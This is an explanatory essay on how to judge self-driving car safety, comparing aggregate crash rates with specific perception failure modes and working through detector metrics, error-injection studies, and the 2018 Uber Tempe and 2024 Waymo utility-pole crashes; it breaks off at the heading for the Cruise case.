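# Judging Self-Driving Cars by Crash Statistics or by What They Fail to Recognise

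## Two ways to judge whether a self-driving car is safe

Engineers and regulators call a self-driving car's hardware and software an automated driving system, or ADS, when they do all the driving within set conditions without needing a human driver. Waymo, a sister company of Google, is the leading American operator. Its robotaxis had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by June 2026. Waymo calls these rider-only miles, although they include empty trips between fares.

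A self-driving car might injure far fewer people than human drivers would over the same distance, yet sometimes fail to tell a person from an obstacle. The crash record already includes every injury this weakness has caused, so one could argue that the weakness doesn't matter. But the record covers only the roads, weather and encounters the cars have had so far, and it combines everybody's injuries into one total.

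*AI vs. Human Drivers*, published by the security writer Bruce Schneier in December 2025, presents a public defender of each position. A neurosurgeon writing in the New York Times called driverless cars a "public health breakthrough" and compared them to a treatment so effective that researchers end the trial early. The other defender, who co-wrote *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*, objected that a drug company could not excuse deaths in a trial by arguing that the patients would have died anyway. The drug comparison probably helps the neurosurgeon more, because patients do die in trials, and the monitors who can stop a trial check whether more patients die on the drug than off it. But those monitors also look for specific side effects, and a drug that does good on average can still carry a warning for the patients it harms.

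### Crash records and failure modes

Aggregate outcome data count crashes or injuries over all miles driven, usually as a rate per million miles. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The other kind of evidence is a failure mode, a specific, repeatable way in which a system goes wrong. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars kept driving into active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo said that the latest incidents on one highway had involved no collisions or injuries.

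These two facts are compatible. Waymo's 82% figure covers only surface streets, because the company has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. A car can also enter a closed lane many times before it encounters a worker there.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, said in a statement in Smart Cities Dive that self-driving cars should be judged by data from millions of miles, not by a viral video or an isolated incident. That is fair for isolated incidents, but a failure mode is a pattern, and the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), acts on patterns. The safety engineer Philip Koopman points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that a vehicle with an acceptable crash rate can still face a recall over one dangerous behaviour.

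### From sensor to steering

An ADS drives by repeating a series of steps many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) gather raw signals. Detection locates objects in those signals, and classification identifies what kind of object each one is, such as a child, a traffic cone or a plastic bag. Tracking links sightings of one object over time to estimate its motion. Prediction estimates where the object will go next, and planning chooses the car's path and speed. If a child steps out from behind a parked van, the system has to detect a new shape at the edge of the van, classify it as a pedestrian, track its movement into the road, predict that it will reach the lane in about a second, and brake. Waymo (2024) gives a similar description of its own cars, which also use microphones as sensors.

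An error early in the chain can spoil every later step. In a perceptual failure, the system misses an object, gives it the wrong label or loses track of it. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and the law professor William Widen explain that a system whose training data contained too few people in yellow clothing might fail to recognise a road worker in yellow as a person. They also describe a real crash in which a robotaxi detected both halves of an articulated bus, tracked only the front half, and drove into the back of the bus.

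Other failures arise in planning rather than recognition. One driving automation system rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph because its makers had programmed it to. Planning and recognition failures can be hard to tell apart. Waymo recalled its cars in June 2026 over earlier construction-zone incidents. According to the recall notice in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the cars failed to recognise the zone "and/or" wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards.

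The steps are also less separate in current cars than this account suggests. Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end model, in which one network learns to go from sensor data to driving, and Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that Waymo has moved partly in the same direction. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes stages that train together but still produce explicit objects, which help the car check its decisions. A separate layer of software verifies each planned path. A vision-language model, which interprets images using general knowledge, adds slower judgements, such as a hint to turn round when a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lane beside it is clear. Waymo (2026) considers such models too slow for real-time control. A tester can still check what label a Waymo car gave an object,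 but may have only the car's behaviour to go on when a network produces no labels.

### What goes into a crash rate

Ten crashes in one million miles is a worse record than twenty crashes in ten million, so crash counts need to be compared with exposure, which is how often a vehicle meets a given situation, measured in miles or encounters. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, while its crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. A fleet can also drive many miles with little exposure to a particular situation, for example if it passes only fifty construction zones in a million miles.

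Engineers usually define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, or how bad the harm is. A fleet with ten car-park scrapes per million miles may well be safer than one with two crashes per million miles that each put somebody in hospital. Scrapes are common. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. The company therefore publishes separate rates for crashes with any injury, crashes that set off an airbag, and crashes that seriously injure or kill someone.

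The human benchmark is the human crash rate used for comparison with an ADS. If people crash four times per million miles and the ADS crashes once, its rate is 75% lower. The result depends on which drivers the benchmark covers. Waymo uses a benchmark of 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a system with two injury crashes per million miles would have a slightly higher rate than human drivers in Phoenix and a 70% lower rate than those in San Francisco.

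Chance matters too, and a confidence interval allows for it by giving the range of true rates that fit the observed count at a stated level of confidence, here 95%. Waymo illustrates this with a school district where 30% of students fail an exam. If ten students fail in a class of 20, the failure rate is 50%, but the class is so small that the interval runs from about 24% to 92%. That range includes 30%, so the class may be no different from the district. If only one student in a class of 20 fails, the interval ends at about 28%, so the gap is wide enough to show a real difference even in a class this small. Four crashes in 2 million miles and forty in 20 million are the same rate, but the interval is 0.5 to 5.1 crashes per million miles for the first and 1.4 to 2.7 for the second. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety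 (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, puts Waymo's crash rate at 4% above the human rate in Austin and 68% below it over four cities together. The Austin sample was small, however, and a gap of 4% could easily be due to chance.

Operating conditions are the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which an ADS is designed to drive. A crash rate applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. Waymo's cities have no appreciable snowfall, so its comparison with human drivers doesn't show how safe its cars are in snow. Koopman and Widen add that a driverless car has no human pilot or driver responsible for noticing when conditions have become too bad to go on. The ADS has to detect this itself, perhaps in a sudden downpour on a day with a sunny forecast, and then respond in a reasonably safe way.

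### Driverless cars and supervised ones

Many cars on sale today steer, brake and change lanes on their own but are not driverless. Engineers sort driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4, which means they need no human supervision under certain conditions. General Motors' Super Cruise, Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are Level 2, so a person must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over. As Tesla rightly says in its *Article 39* dashboard, the company's case to European regulators, the level describes how responsibility is divided between the person and the system, not how well the system drives.

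Crash figures for a Level 2 system therefore measure the driver and the software together. Tesla accepts this, writing that its safety case is "not contingent on flawless performance" by the software and crediting the driver's ability to take over as part of the result. The combined figure can hide how often the software fails. In a hypothetical case, if the software made 100 mistakes per million miles that would each cause a crash, and the driver corrected 99 of them, the record would show one crash per million miles. A driverless car with two crashes per million miles would look twice as dangerous, even though the supervised software would crash 50 times as often as the driverless car if no one corrected it.

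The driving conditions also differ. Owners choose when to switch on a Level 2 system, and Koopman suspects they choose the easier miles. Tesla's fleet comparison separates results by road type, but the company concedes that it cannot control for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the scene.

Official crash counts do not solve the problem either. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies must report driverless crashes that cause certain property damage. For Level 2 systems, they need to report a crash only if somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or the crash involves a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Manufacturers of Level 2 cars may not hear of a crash at all. Federal investigators found that Ford had no way to learn of reportable crashes like those in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and NTSB's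 *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* concludes that nobody can be sure the Level 2 data are complete. The order also does not require companies to report their mileage, and when NHTSA first released the data, it warned against using them to rank manufacturers.

Crash data for a single car model can now include both driverless and supervised driving. Tesla began commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026 with the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). By mid-November, federal data listed eight Cybercab crashes. Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần*, a Vietnamese news report, divides them into two groups: four crashes of driverless cars in Austin, all below 5 mph and without injuries, and four of test cars with a steering wheel and a supervising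 driver, including one at 53 mph on a Philadelphia highway. The combined total would not measure the safety of either group. The IIHS researchers avoid this kind of mixing in the paper behind their study, *Rise of the machines*, by limiting their results to the Level 4 vehicles they studied in driverless operation.

### Average safety, safety in each situation, and deployment

Arguments about self-driving cars tend to treat three different questions as one: whether the system is safer on average, whether it is safe in each situation it will encounter, and whether it is acceptable to put it on the road.

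Aggregate outcome data can show whether a self-driving system causes less harm on average than the human driving it replaces. If it does, the system has a positive risk balance. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that people usually state this balance in terms of deaths, and recommends also counting injuries and checking whether vulnerable road users bear more of the risk.

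That check belongs to the question about each situation, which can have a bad answer even when the average is good. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If 80 drivers and passengers and 20 pedestrians died before, then 10 drivers and passengers and 40 pedestrians die now. The standard that addresses such cases, absence of unreasonable risk, allows no unacceptable hazard to remain, whatever the average. Carmakers usually apply it by listing hazards and reducing the risk of each one. This leaves a gap, because ISO 26262, the main international standard for failures in vehicle systems, does not explicitly require anyone to work out the net risk of all the hazards together.

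The decision to deploy self-driving cars depends on both of these matters and on others. Waymo says that a lower crash rate does not establish that its cars are "safe enough". Before each release, it argues that they are safe enough through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Other considerations have little to do with how well the car drives. The journalist David Zipper, quoted in Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026), warns that robotaxis could lead people to take many more car trips or to give up public transport. The article also cites San Francisco, where traffic injuries went from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, but this is weak evidence because a fleet that drives a small share of a city's miles would barely change the total.

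Waymo replies that its cars would have to raise total driving by more than 80% before they caused a net increase in crashes. The net effect depends on what each robotaxi trip replaces. At Waymo's reported injury-crash rate, a robotaxi could drive more than five miles for every mile of human driving it replaced before it caused more injury crashes than it prevented. If the passenger would otherwise have taken the bus, the trip takes no human-driven car off the road, so every robotaxi mile adds some risk.

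## When it matters what the car thinks an object is

A car can stop for an object without identifying it. Braking is the right response whether a sofa, a cow or a stalled lorry is blocking the lane. But driving involves more than stopping for obstacles, so classification errors matter, and a child whom the software mistakes for a postbox is less safe than one it recognises.

### Stopping for things without naming them

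Most detectors in self-driving cars are neural networks that learn from labelled examples, so they may miss an object unlike anything in their training data. An occupancy map avoids this problem by recording only which parts of the surrounding space are full. It divides the space into small cells and stores an estimate of the chance that each one contains something solid. A lidar pulse that bounces back from a cell raises that cell's estimate and lowers the estimates for the cells the pulse crossed on the way. Suppose a cell starts at even odds and each returning pulse triples them. After three returns the odds are 27 to 1, or about 96%, and the planner can treat the cell as blocked without knowing what is in it. Neural networks can also fill in such a map from camera images, but the result then depends on training data again.

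Other methods look for obstacles directly in the lidar points. One of them, Depth Clustering, removes the points that belong to the ground, groups the rest into clusters, and treats each cluster as an obstacle. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) derives the method's limits mathematically, which nobody has managed for the large networks in driving software. Under stated conditions, the method always detects an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height is at least *ax* + *b*, where *a* and *b* depend on the lidar and the settings, so it can detect taller obstacles from further away. The rule also gives a safe top speed. If a car is certain to detect anything 10 cm tall from 40 metres (an invented figure), reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², it can stop for a stationary obstacle from about 48 mph.

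The same group then built a safety layer on this method. It runs beside the neural network and stops the car when it finds an obstacle in the path that the network has missed. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) also gives a short proof that avoiding collisions requires no classification. The car has to reach its destination without entering the space that any obstacle occupies. Those spaces can be combined into a single region, so the car only needs to know the outline of that region and doesn't need to identify the obstacles in it.

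The proof is correct, but it assumes a lot. Obstacles move, so the car needs to know which space they will occupy at each later moment of its path, and for a pedestrian it has to predict this. Bansal and colleagues accept that classification helps with predictive tracking and planning manoeuvres. A car could manage without labels by assuming that any object might move in any direction, but it could hardly drive down a street if it had to treat every postbox as if it could move like a running child.

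The safety layer already has a milder version of this problem, because its only response is a full stop. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to make the layer less disruptive. Their version first sends the neural network the safety limit its plan would break and requests a new plan. It stops the car only if the new plan fails too. The guarantee still covers only whether an obstacle exists.

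Missed objects account for some of the worst crashes. *Perception Simplex* lists four fatal crashes of cars under automated control for which investigators had published reports. In three, the system failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a roadside crash cushion. The fourth was the 2018 Uber crash, in which the system kept changing its label for a pedestrian.

### What a correct label adds

Identifying an object helps the car predict how it will move. A postbox stays put and an adult at the kerb usually waits, but a child or a dog may run. If the car recognises one, it can slow down or leave more room before the child or dog enters its path.

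Some objects matter only because of what they mean. A red light doesn't block the road, so a detector that registers only geometry gives the car no reason to stop for it. Other objects, such as a plastic bag, are in the way but harmless, and braking hard for one may get the car hit from behind. The opposite mistake is to treat a solid object as safe to hit, and such an error preceded a Waymo car's collision with a utility pole. Labels also matter after a crash. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape with another car, but dangerous when a person is trapped underneath, as in the Cruise dragging crash.

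Mori, Brown and Peters (2023), in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, used German traffic law to work out how many categories a self-driving car needs. They listed what the law requires a driver to do about each kind of object and merged the kinds that call for the same behaviour. This gave them 39 categories, to which they added six for differences in likely injury or erratic movement. nuScenes, a public collection of annotated drives that researchers use to train and test detectors, has 23 object classes. The two counts don't measure quite the same thing, because about half of the 39 are things a car can't collide with, such as types of location. Mori and colleagues derived their list by argument and say that it still needs validation.

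More usefully, Mori and colleagues point out that some mistakes matter more than others, and that the direction of a mistake counts. Mistaking a tree for a pole may not matter, while mistaking a person for a pole may be critical. Mistaking a child for a dog may be worse than the reverse. Among the legal categories, they found only two cases where always choosing the more cautious label when in doubt would solve the problem. Most other confusions led directly to breaking a rule.

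### A formula for the harm

One formula brings these cases together. The expected harm per mile from perceptual errors, *H*, is a sum over all the situations *s* that the car meets:

$$H = \sum_s n_s \times p_s \times u_s \times h_s$$

Here *n* is the number of encounters with the situation per mile, *p* is the chance of a perceptual error in each encounter, *u* is the chance that nothing compensates for the error, and *h* is the severity of the harm that follows. The detector may compensate by getting the object right a moment later, the safety layer by braking, or the pedestrian by jumping back. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) uses the behaviour of surrounding traffic to correct wrong labels for traffic lights and obstacles. If every car nearby stops at a light that the network has labelled green, the label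 is probably wrong.

Because the factors multiply, a bad classifier is harmless wherever *u* or *h* is close to zero. In tests for *Natural Adversaries* (2024), one system labelled a large rubbish bin as a vehicle. A car steers round a bin much as it does a parked vehicle, so it could make this mistake often without hurting anyone. The same system missed a shopping trolley altogether, so the planner would not steer the car round it.

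The number of recognition errors a car makes can be a poor guide to the harm they cause, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a car passes one bin per mile and mislabels half of them, with no effect on its driving. It passes a child near the kerb once every 100 miles and mislabels one child in 100. Of the mislabelled children, one in 1,000 steps out when the car is too close to stop at its normal speed. The bin errors are 5,000 times as common as the errors about children but cause no harm. The errors about children injure one child every ten million miles, or 0.1 injury crashes per million miles. That rate would be hard to notice beside the 1.95 in Waymo's human benchmark for Phoenix.

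The factor *u* is the hardest to estimate, because whatever causes an error may also disable the safeguard. Heavy rain, for example, can degrade the cameras and the lidar at once. The formula leaves out crashes in which the car perceives everything correctly but plans badly.

### Ten metres

Suppose a child standing on the pavement steps into the road 10 metres ahead of a car. The car detects the child at once, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s².

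At 25 mph, or 11.2 metres per second, the car covers about 3.4 metres before the brakes act, which leaves 6.6 metres. Braking over a distance *d* at a rate *a* reduces the square of the speed by 2*ad*, so the car reaches the child at about 5.6 metres per second, or 12.6 mph. If it had recognised a child on the pavement and slowed to 15 mph beforehand, it would have covered 2.0 metres while reacting and 3.2 while braking, and stopped about 4.8 metres short of the child.

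Detection worked equally well in both cases. The outcomes differed because of how the car had classified the child before the child moved. Slowing to 22 mph, rather than 15 mph, would have been enough for the car to stop just short of the child. Late detection is worse still. If the car travelling at 25 mph had taken 0.8 seconds to react instead of 0.3, it would have hit the child at about 23.5 mph.

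A car could get the same protection without labels by slowing to 15 mph beside anything that might be a child, but passengers and the drivers behind them would probably not tolerate this for long. A reliable label lets the car slow down only where it needs to, so Cruise's difficulty recognising children matters even where its cars could detect that something was there.

### Injecting errors on purpose

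Blinding cars on public roads to measure *u* would be irresponsible, so researchers measure it in simulation. They often alter the list of objects that the perception system sends to the planner, without simulating cameras or lidar. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) cites an argument that photorealistic simulation may be unnecessary if the injected errors have realistic patterns.

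*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) reports 18,356 simulated crossings of a junction without traffic lights. The self-driving car had to find a gap between five cars that had right of way and were travelling at up to 54 km/h (34 mph). It crashed in roughly 1% of the 8,695 runs in which the researchers injected no extra errors. In the other 9,661 runs they injected one of six errors, and the odds of a collision were 3.1 times as high.

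| Injected error | What reached the planner | Odds of a collision compared with no injected error |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One crossing car was absent | 5.2 times |
| Blind region | Nothing in a strip 40° to 60° wide | 4.9 times |
| Angular drift | Cars in the wrong direction by 5° to 25° | 2.5 times |
| Phantom | An extra car that did not exist | 2.2 times |
| Latency | Everything 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late | 1.8 times |
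| Linear drift | Cars nearer or further than they really were | 1.5 times (could be chance) |

The effects behind each row's average vary widely. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect on the odds of a collision, but 0.58 seconds tripled them. A drift of 25° to the right raised the odds sevenfold, while drifts to the left made no detectable difference. When Nascimento and colleagues removed or invented the first crossing car, the odds rose sixfold, but doing the same with the third car cut them by three quarters. They attribute this to the layout of the junction and the timing of the traffic. The same error can therefore have a very different *u* a few seconds later.

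The collision odds also rose as the errors became more frequent. They didn't change detectably when an error was active 1% or 5% of the time, but were 2.4 times as high at 10% and 8.5 times as high at 50%. The injected errors probably didn't cause another of the study's results, a drop in the average gap to the nearest car from 8.6 metres to 7.0. The gap shrank just as much when the error was active only 1% of the time. An error that rare can hardly have moved the average so far, so something else probably differed between those runs and the baseline.

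None of the six errors was a wrong label on its own, and the simulation had no pedestrians. The study is good evidence that missing an object is dangerous, but it doesn't test what happens when a car detects a child and classifies the child as something else.

Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, calculated accident probabilities instead of simulating individual crossings. Their model car moves at random between eight states, defined by whether it is fast or slow, at a junction or not, and facing a hazard that requires braking or not. They used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often it changes state. They then assumed perfect planning and let perception briefly overlook one hazard in 1,000. Over 9,100 hours of driving, the chance of a serious accident was about 0.1%, and the chance of a minor one was 0.12%. Making perception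 ten times as reliable cut both figures to about a tenth.

These figures depend heavily on *u*. Even with only one hazard an hour, the car would overlook about nine in 9,100 hours, so a 0.1% chance of a serious accident means that almost no miss leads to one. Popov and colleagues had no data on how often a late detection ends in an accident, so they tried a range of values. The model's definition of severity also suits only collisions between cars, because it classes any accident below 15 metres per second (34 mph) as minor, which would include hitting the child in the example above.

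In separate calculations, Popov and colleagues assumed perfect perception and let planning fail. At the higher of the two planning failure rates they tried, the chance of a serious accident was 1.2%, about twelve times the figure for perception failures. This is a reason to look at individual crashes before crediting a low crash rate to good perception or blaming a high one on bad perception. It doesn't show that planning is the bigger danger on real roads, because they chose the failure rates for perception and planning themselves and defined them differently.

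### Scoring a detector by the harm its errors could do

Developers can't run thousands of simulated drives for every new version of a detector, so they score it on recorded scenes. The usual score is mean average precision, or mAP. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Average precision combines the two over a range of confidence levels, and mAP averages the result over all classes. A wrong label usually counts as two errors, a missed object in one class and a false alarm in another. The nuScenes Detection Score, or NDS, gives half its weight to mAP and half to errors in properties such as position, size and speed.

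Neither score depends on what the car was doing at the time. Missing a parked car far down the road counts as much as missing one that brakes just ahead. The scores measure something like *p*, but not *u* or *h*.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed scoring a detector by how much its errors change the car's plan. They trained a neural network on about 1.2 million recorded trajectories to predict where a car will go in the next four seconds, given a map and the objects around it. The network runs twice on each scene, once with the true objects and once with those the detector reported. Each run gives a probability for every position on a grid. The score, called planning KL-divergence or PKL, adds up the difference between the two sets of probabilities over the future moments *t*:

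$$\text{PKL} = \sum_t D_{KL}\big(P(x_t \mid \text{true objects}) \,\|\, P(x_t \mid \text{detected objects})\big)$$

Here *x* is the car's position and *D*<sub>KL</sub> is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. PKL is zero for a perfect detector and stays low when the detector's mistakes don't affect the car's plan. A phantom vehicle directly in front of a moving car raises PKL a lot, while several phantom pedestrians near a car waiting at a light raise it only a little.

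Philion and colleagues also picked scenes in which PKL and NDS ranked two sets of errors differently, and asked online workers which set was more dangerous. The workers' answers matched PKL's ranking in 79% of 730 responses, although their comments suggest that some misunderstood the task. A serious gap in PKL is that its planner receives the outlines of detected objects but not their classes. If a detector mistook a child for a postbox of the same size in the same place, the score wouldn't change.

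A score that people find sensible may still predict crashes badly. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) trained eight types of detector and saved each one halfway through training and at the end. All 16 versions then drove 36 simulated routes with the same planner. The researchers measured how closely each score correlated with the number of collisions, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. NDS and average precision both reached about 0.90. Two planner-based measures, which were simpler than PKL and compared only the planned paths, reached 0.77 and 0.65. Average precision with extra weight on nearby objects predicted collisions best, at 0.96.

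The standard scores predict collisions better than their critics suggest, at least across a range of good and mediocre detectors. Half of the detectors in the test were only half trained, which probably made them easier to rank. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) also points out that a planner-based score can change when the planner does, even if the detector's output stays the same. And a high correlation over ordinary traffic is little evidence about rare weaknesses. A detector that failed only with children might score almost as well and have almost no extra collisions on 36 routes.

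A good driving score doesn't always mean safe driving either. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight planners' results on recorded scenes with their results in simulated driving. The overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.90, but the collision component reached only 0.45, compared with 0.83 for progress along the route. The simulator penalises slow driving, so a planner can lose points for being cautious.

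Recent measures are meant to estimate the danger of each error more directly. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores a missed object by the hardest braking the car would need to avoid it, and a phantom by the speed the car would lose unnecessarily. In the ten-metre example, the car at 25 mph would have needed to brake at 9.4 m/s² after its reaction time, which is more than it could manage. At 15 mph it would have needed only 2.8 m/s².

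Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, focus on position errors. Their measure penalises a detector for placing the near side of an object further away than it is, or for failing to cover the whole object as seen from the car. Combined with NDS, it had a correlation of 0.93 with collisions in their simulations, compared with 0.81 for NDS alone and 0.70 for mAP. Since the measure is their own, the comparison would be more convincing if another group repeated it.

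They also used the idea in training, by penalising a driving network more for errors on the side of an object nearest the car. On recorded nuScenes scenes, the share of planned paths that led to a collision fell by about 30%, from 0.111% to 0.078%. The network's NDS, the standard score, also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5, so a developer who chose between the two versions by NDS would have picked the one whose planned paths led to more collisions.

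## Three crashes traced to what the system thought it saw

Simulations and detector scores can estimate how often perception errors lead to collisions. A crash investigation traces one error from the sensors to the brakes and can show when the car could still have avoided the harm. Enough detail is public to do this for an Uber test car, a Waymo robotaxi and a Cruise robotaxi.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

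On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph, with a safety driver at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes but doesn't regulate carmakers.

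The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet (107 metres) away. To predict where she would go, the software used the object's earlier positions and the usual goal of that kind of object. Vehicles and bicycles in a lane normally continue along it. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software assumed it would stay where it was.

The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and the label it gave her kept changing. Each time, the software stopped using her earlier positions, as if a new object had just appeared.

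| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
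| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

She was crossing the road throughout, but until 1.2 seconds before impact no prediction put her fully in the car's path. Even with the correct label, the software might not have predicted that she would cross, because it assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a crossing from her movement, but only if it had kept the same label long enough to measure that movement. Uber had good reason to expect people to cross away from crosswalks. It trained its safety drivers to watch for jaywalkers, and the drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

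The rules for braking then made things worse. The software planned to steer round the woman 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency it held off braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real, because Uber was worried about false alarms. The safety driver was supposed to step in, but the software didn't warn her when the pause began. After the pause, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. In Tempe it was too late, so the software sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and began a plan to slow down gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

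Removing the one-second pause would have done little by itself, although the pause was obviously flawed. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within the software's limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because the braking could build up only slowly. To stop short of her within those limits, the car had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact, when the software classified her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

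Volvo's own emergency braking could probably have done better. Uber had switched it off during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of how the woman moved. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

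The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent it. The NTSB also blamed Uber's weak safety culture, including its poor oversight of safety drivers. It listed Arizona's lax supervision and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs as further factors.

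The software's errors began when it misclassified the pedestrian. Because it discarded her earlier positions, each wrong label led to a wrong prediction of her path. The braking rules then removed most of the remaining chance of avoiding the crash.

Uber's crash record gave little hint of this. Its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car. The Uber car hit something in only two: a bent bollard, and a parked car after the safety driver swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle. Anyone going by these numbers would have worried mainly about other drivers rear-ending the test cars. The fleet had also driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles if every trip covered the whole loop.

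The safety drivers probably hid the weakness too. They presumably braked for some jaywalkers the software would have mishandled, and those people don't appear in a crash count. As with the supervised cars on sale today, the record measured the software and the human together.

### Waymo in Phoenix, 2024

On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger drove into a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. Nobody was hurt, but the car was damaged. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), which the company filed with NHTSA as recall 24E-049, says such a collision could happen when four conditions were all true:

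- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge, such as a kerb, between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system had given the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The notice doesn't define "damage score", but the score presumably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do. In Phoenix, the car detected the pole but gave it a low score.

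In *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), a post on his blog Safe Autonomy, Koopman suggests that the software correctly classified the object as a utility pole, but a setting marked all utility poles as acceptable to hit. He calls part of this speculation and says there are other possibilities. The recall notice confirms only the low score, without giving the pole's label or the cause of the defect. If the software instead scored each object by its appearance, it might have given this pole a low score because the pole looked like something flimsy. That would be closer to a classification error than a wrong setting for every pole would be.

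Waymo and Koopman also disagree about the map. Waymo told The Robot Report that the recall addressed "a mapping and software issue". Koopman says there was no mapping error, because the whole surface of the alley is drivable except where the poles stand. The Drive's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis to Give Telephone Poles a Higher Damage Score* (2024) describes the poles as standing at street level within yellow lines. Waymo's notice partly supports the company's account, since it says that adding a hard edge around such poles brings the map up to the company's specifications. But the car had already detected the pole and shouldn't have needed a map to avoid it, so the main fault was the low damage score, whatever caused it.

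The four conditions help to explain why nobody caught the problem earlier. Most poles stand behind a kerb, which the car would stay clear of whatever the pole's score, so in the harm formula something nearly always compensated for the error. Koopman expects that the car could have driven straight down the same alley without trouble, and that the danger arose only when it pulled over. The recall covers software and maps going back to March 2022, so cars may have been driving with the weakness for two years. It applied to 672 cars, Waymo's entire fleet according to ABC News' *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates*.

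The fault couldn't have shown up in Waymo's injury-crash rate, even after the collision, because nobody was injured. In a count of all crashes, it would have been one more low-speed collision. It mattered because the same low score on a pole could have led to a worse crash at a higher speed or with a passenger inside. Waymo found the cause by investigating the individual crash, starting the day after it happened, and every car had new software within two weeks.

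### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

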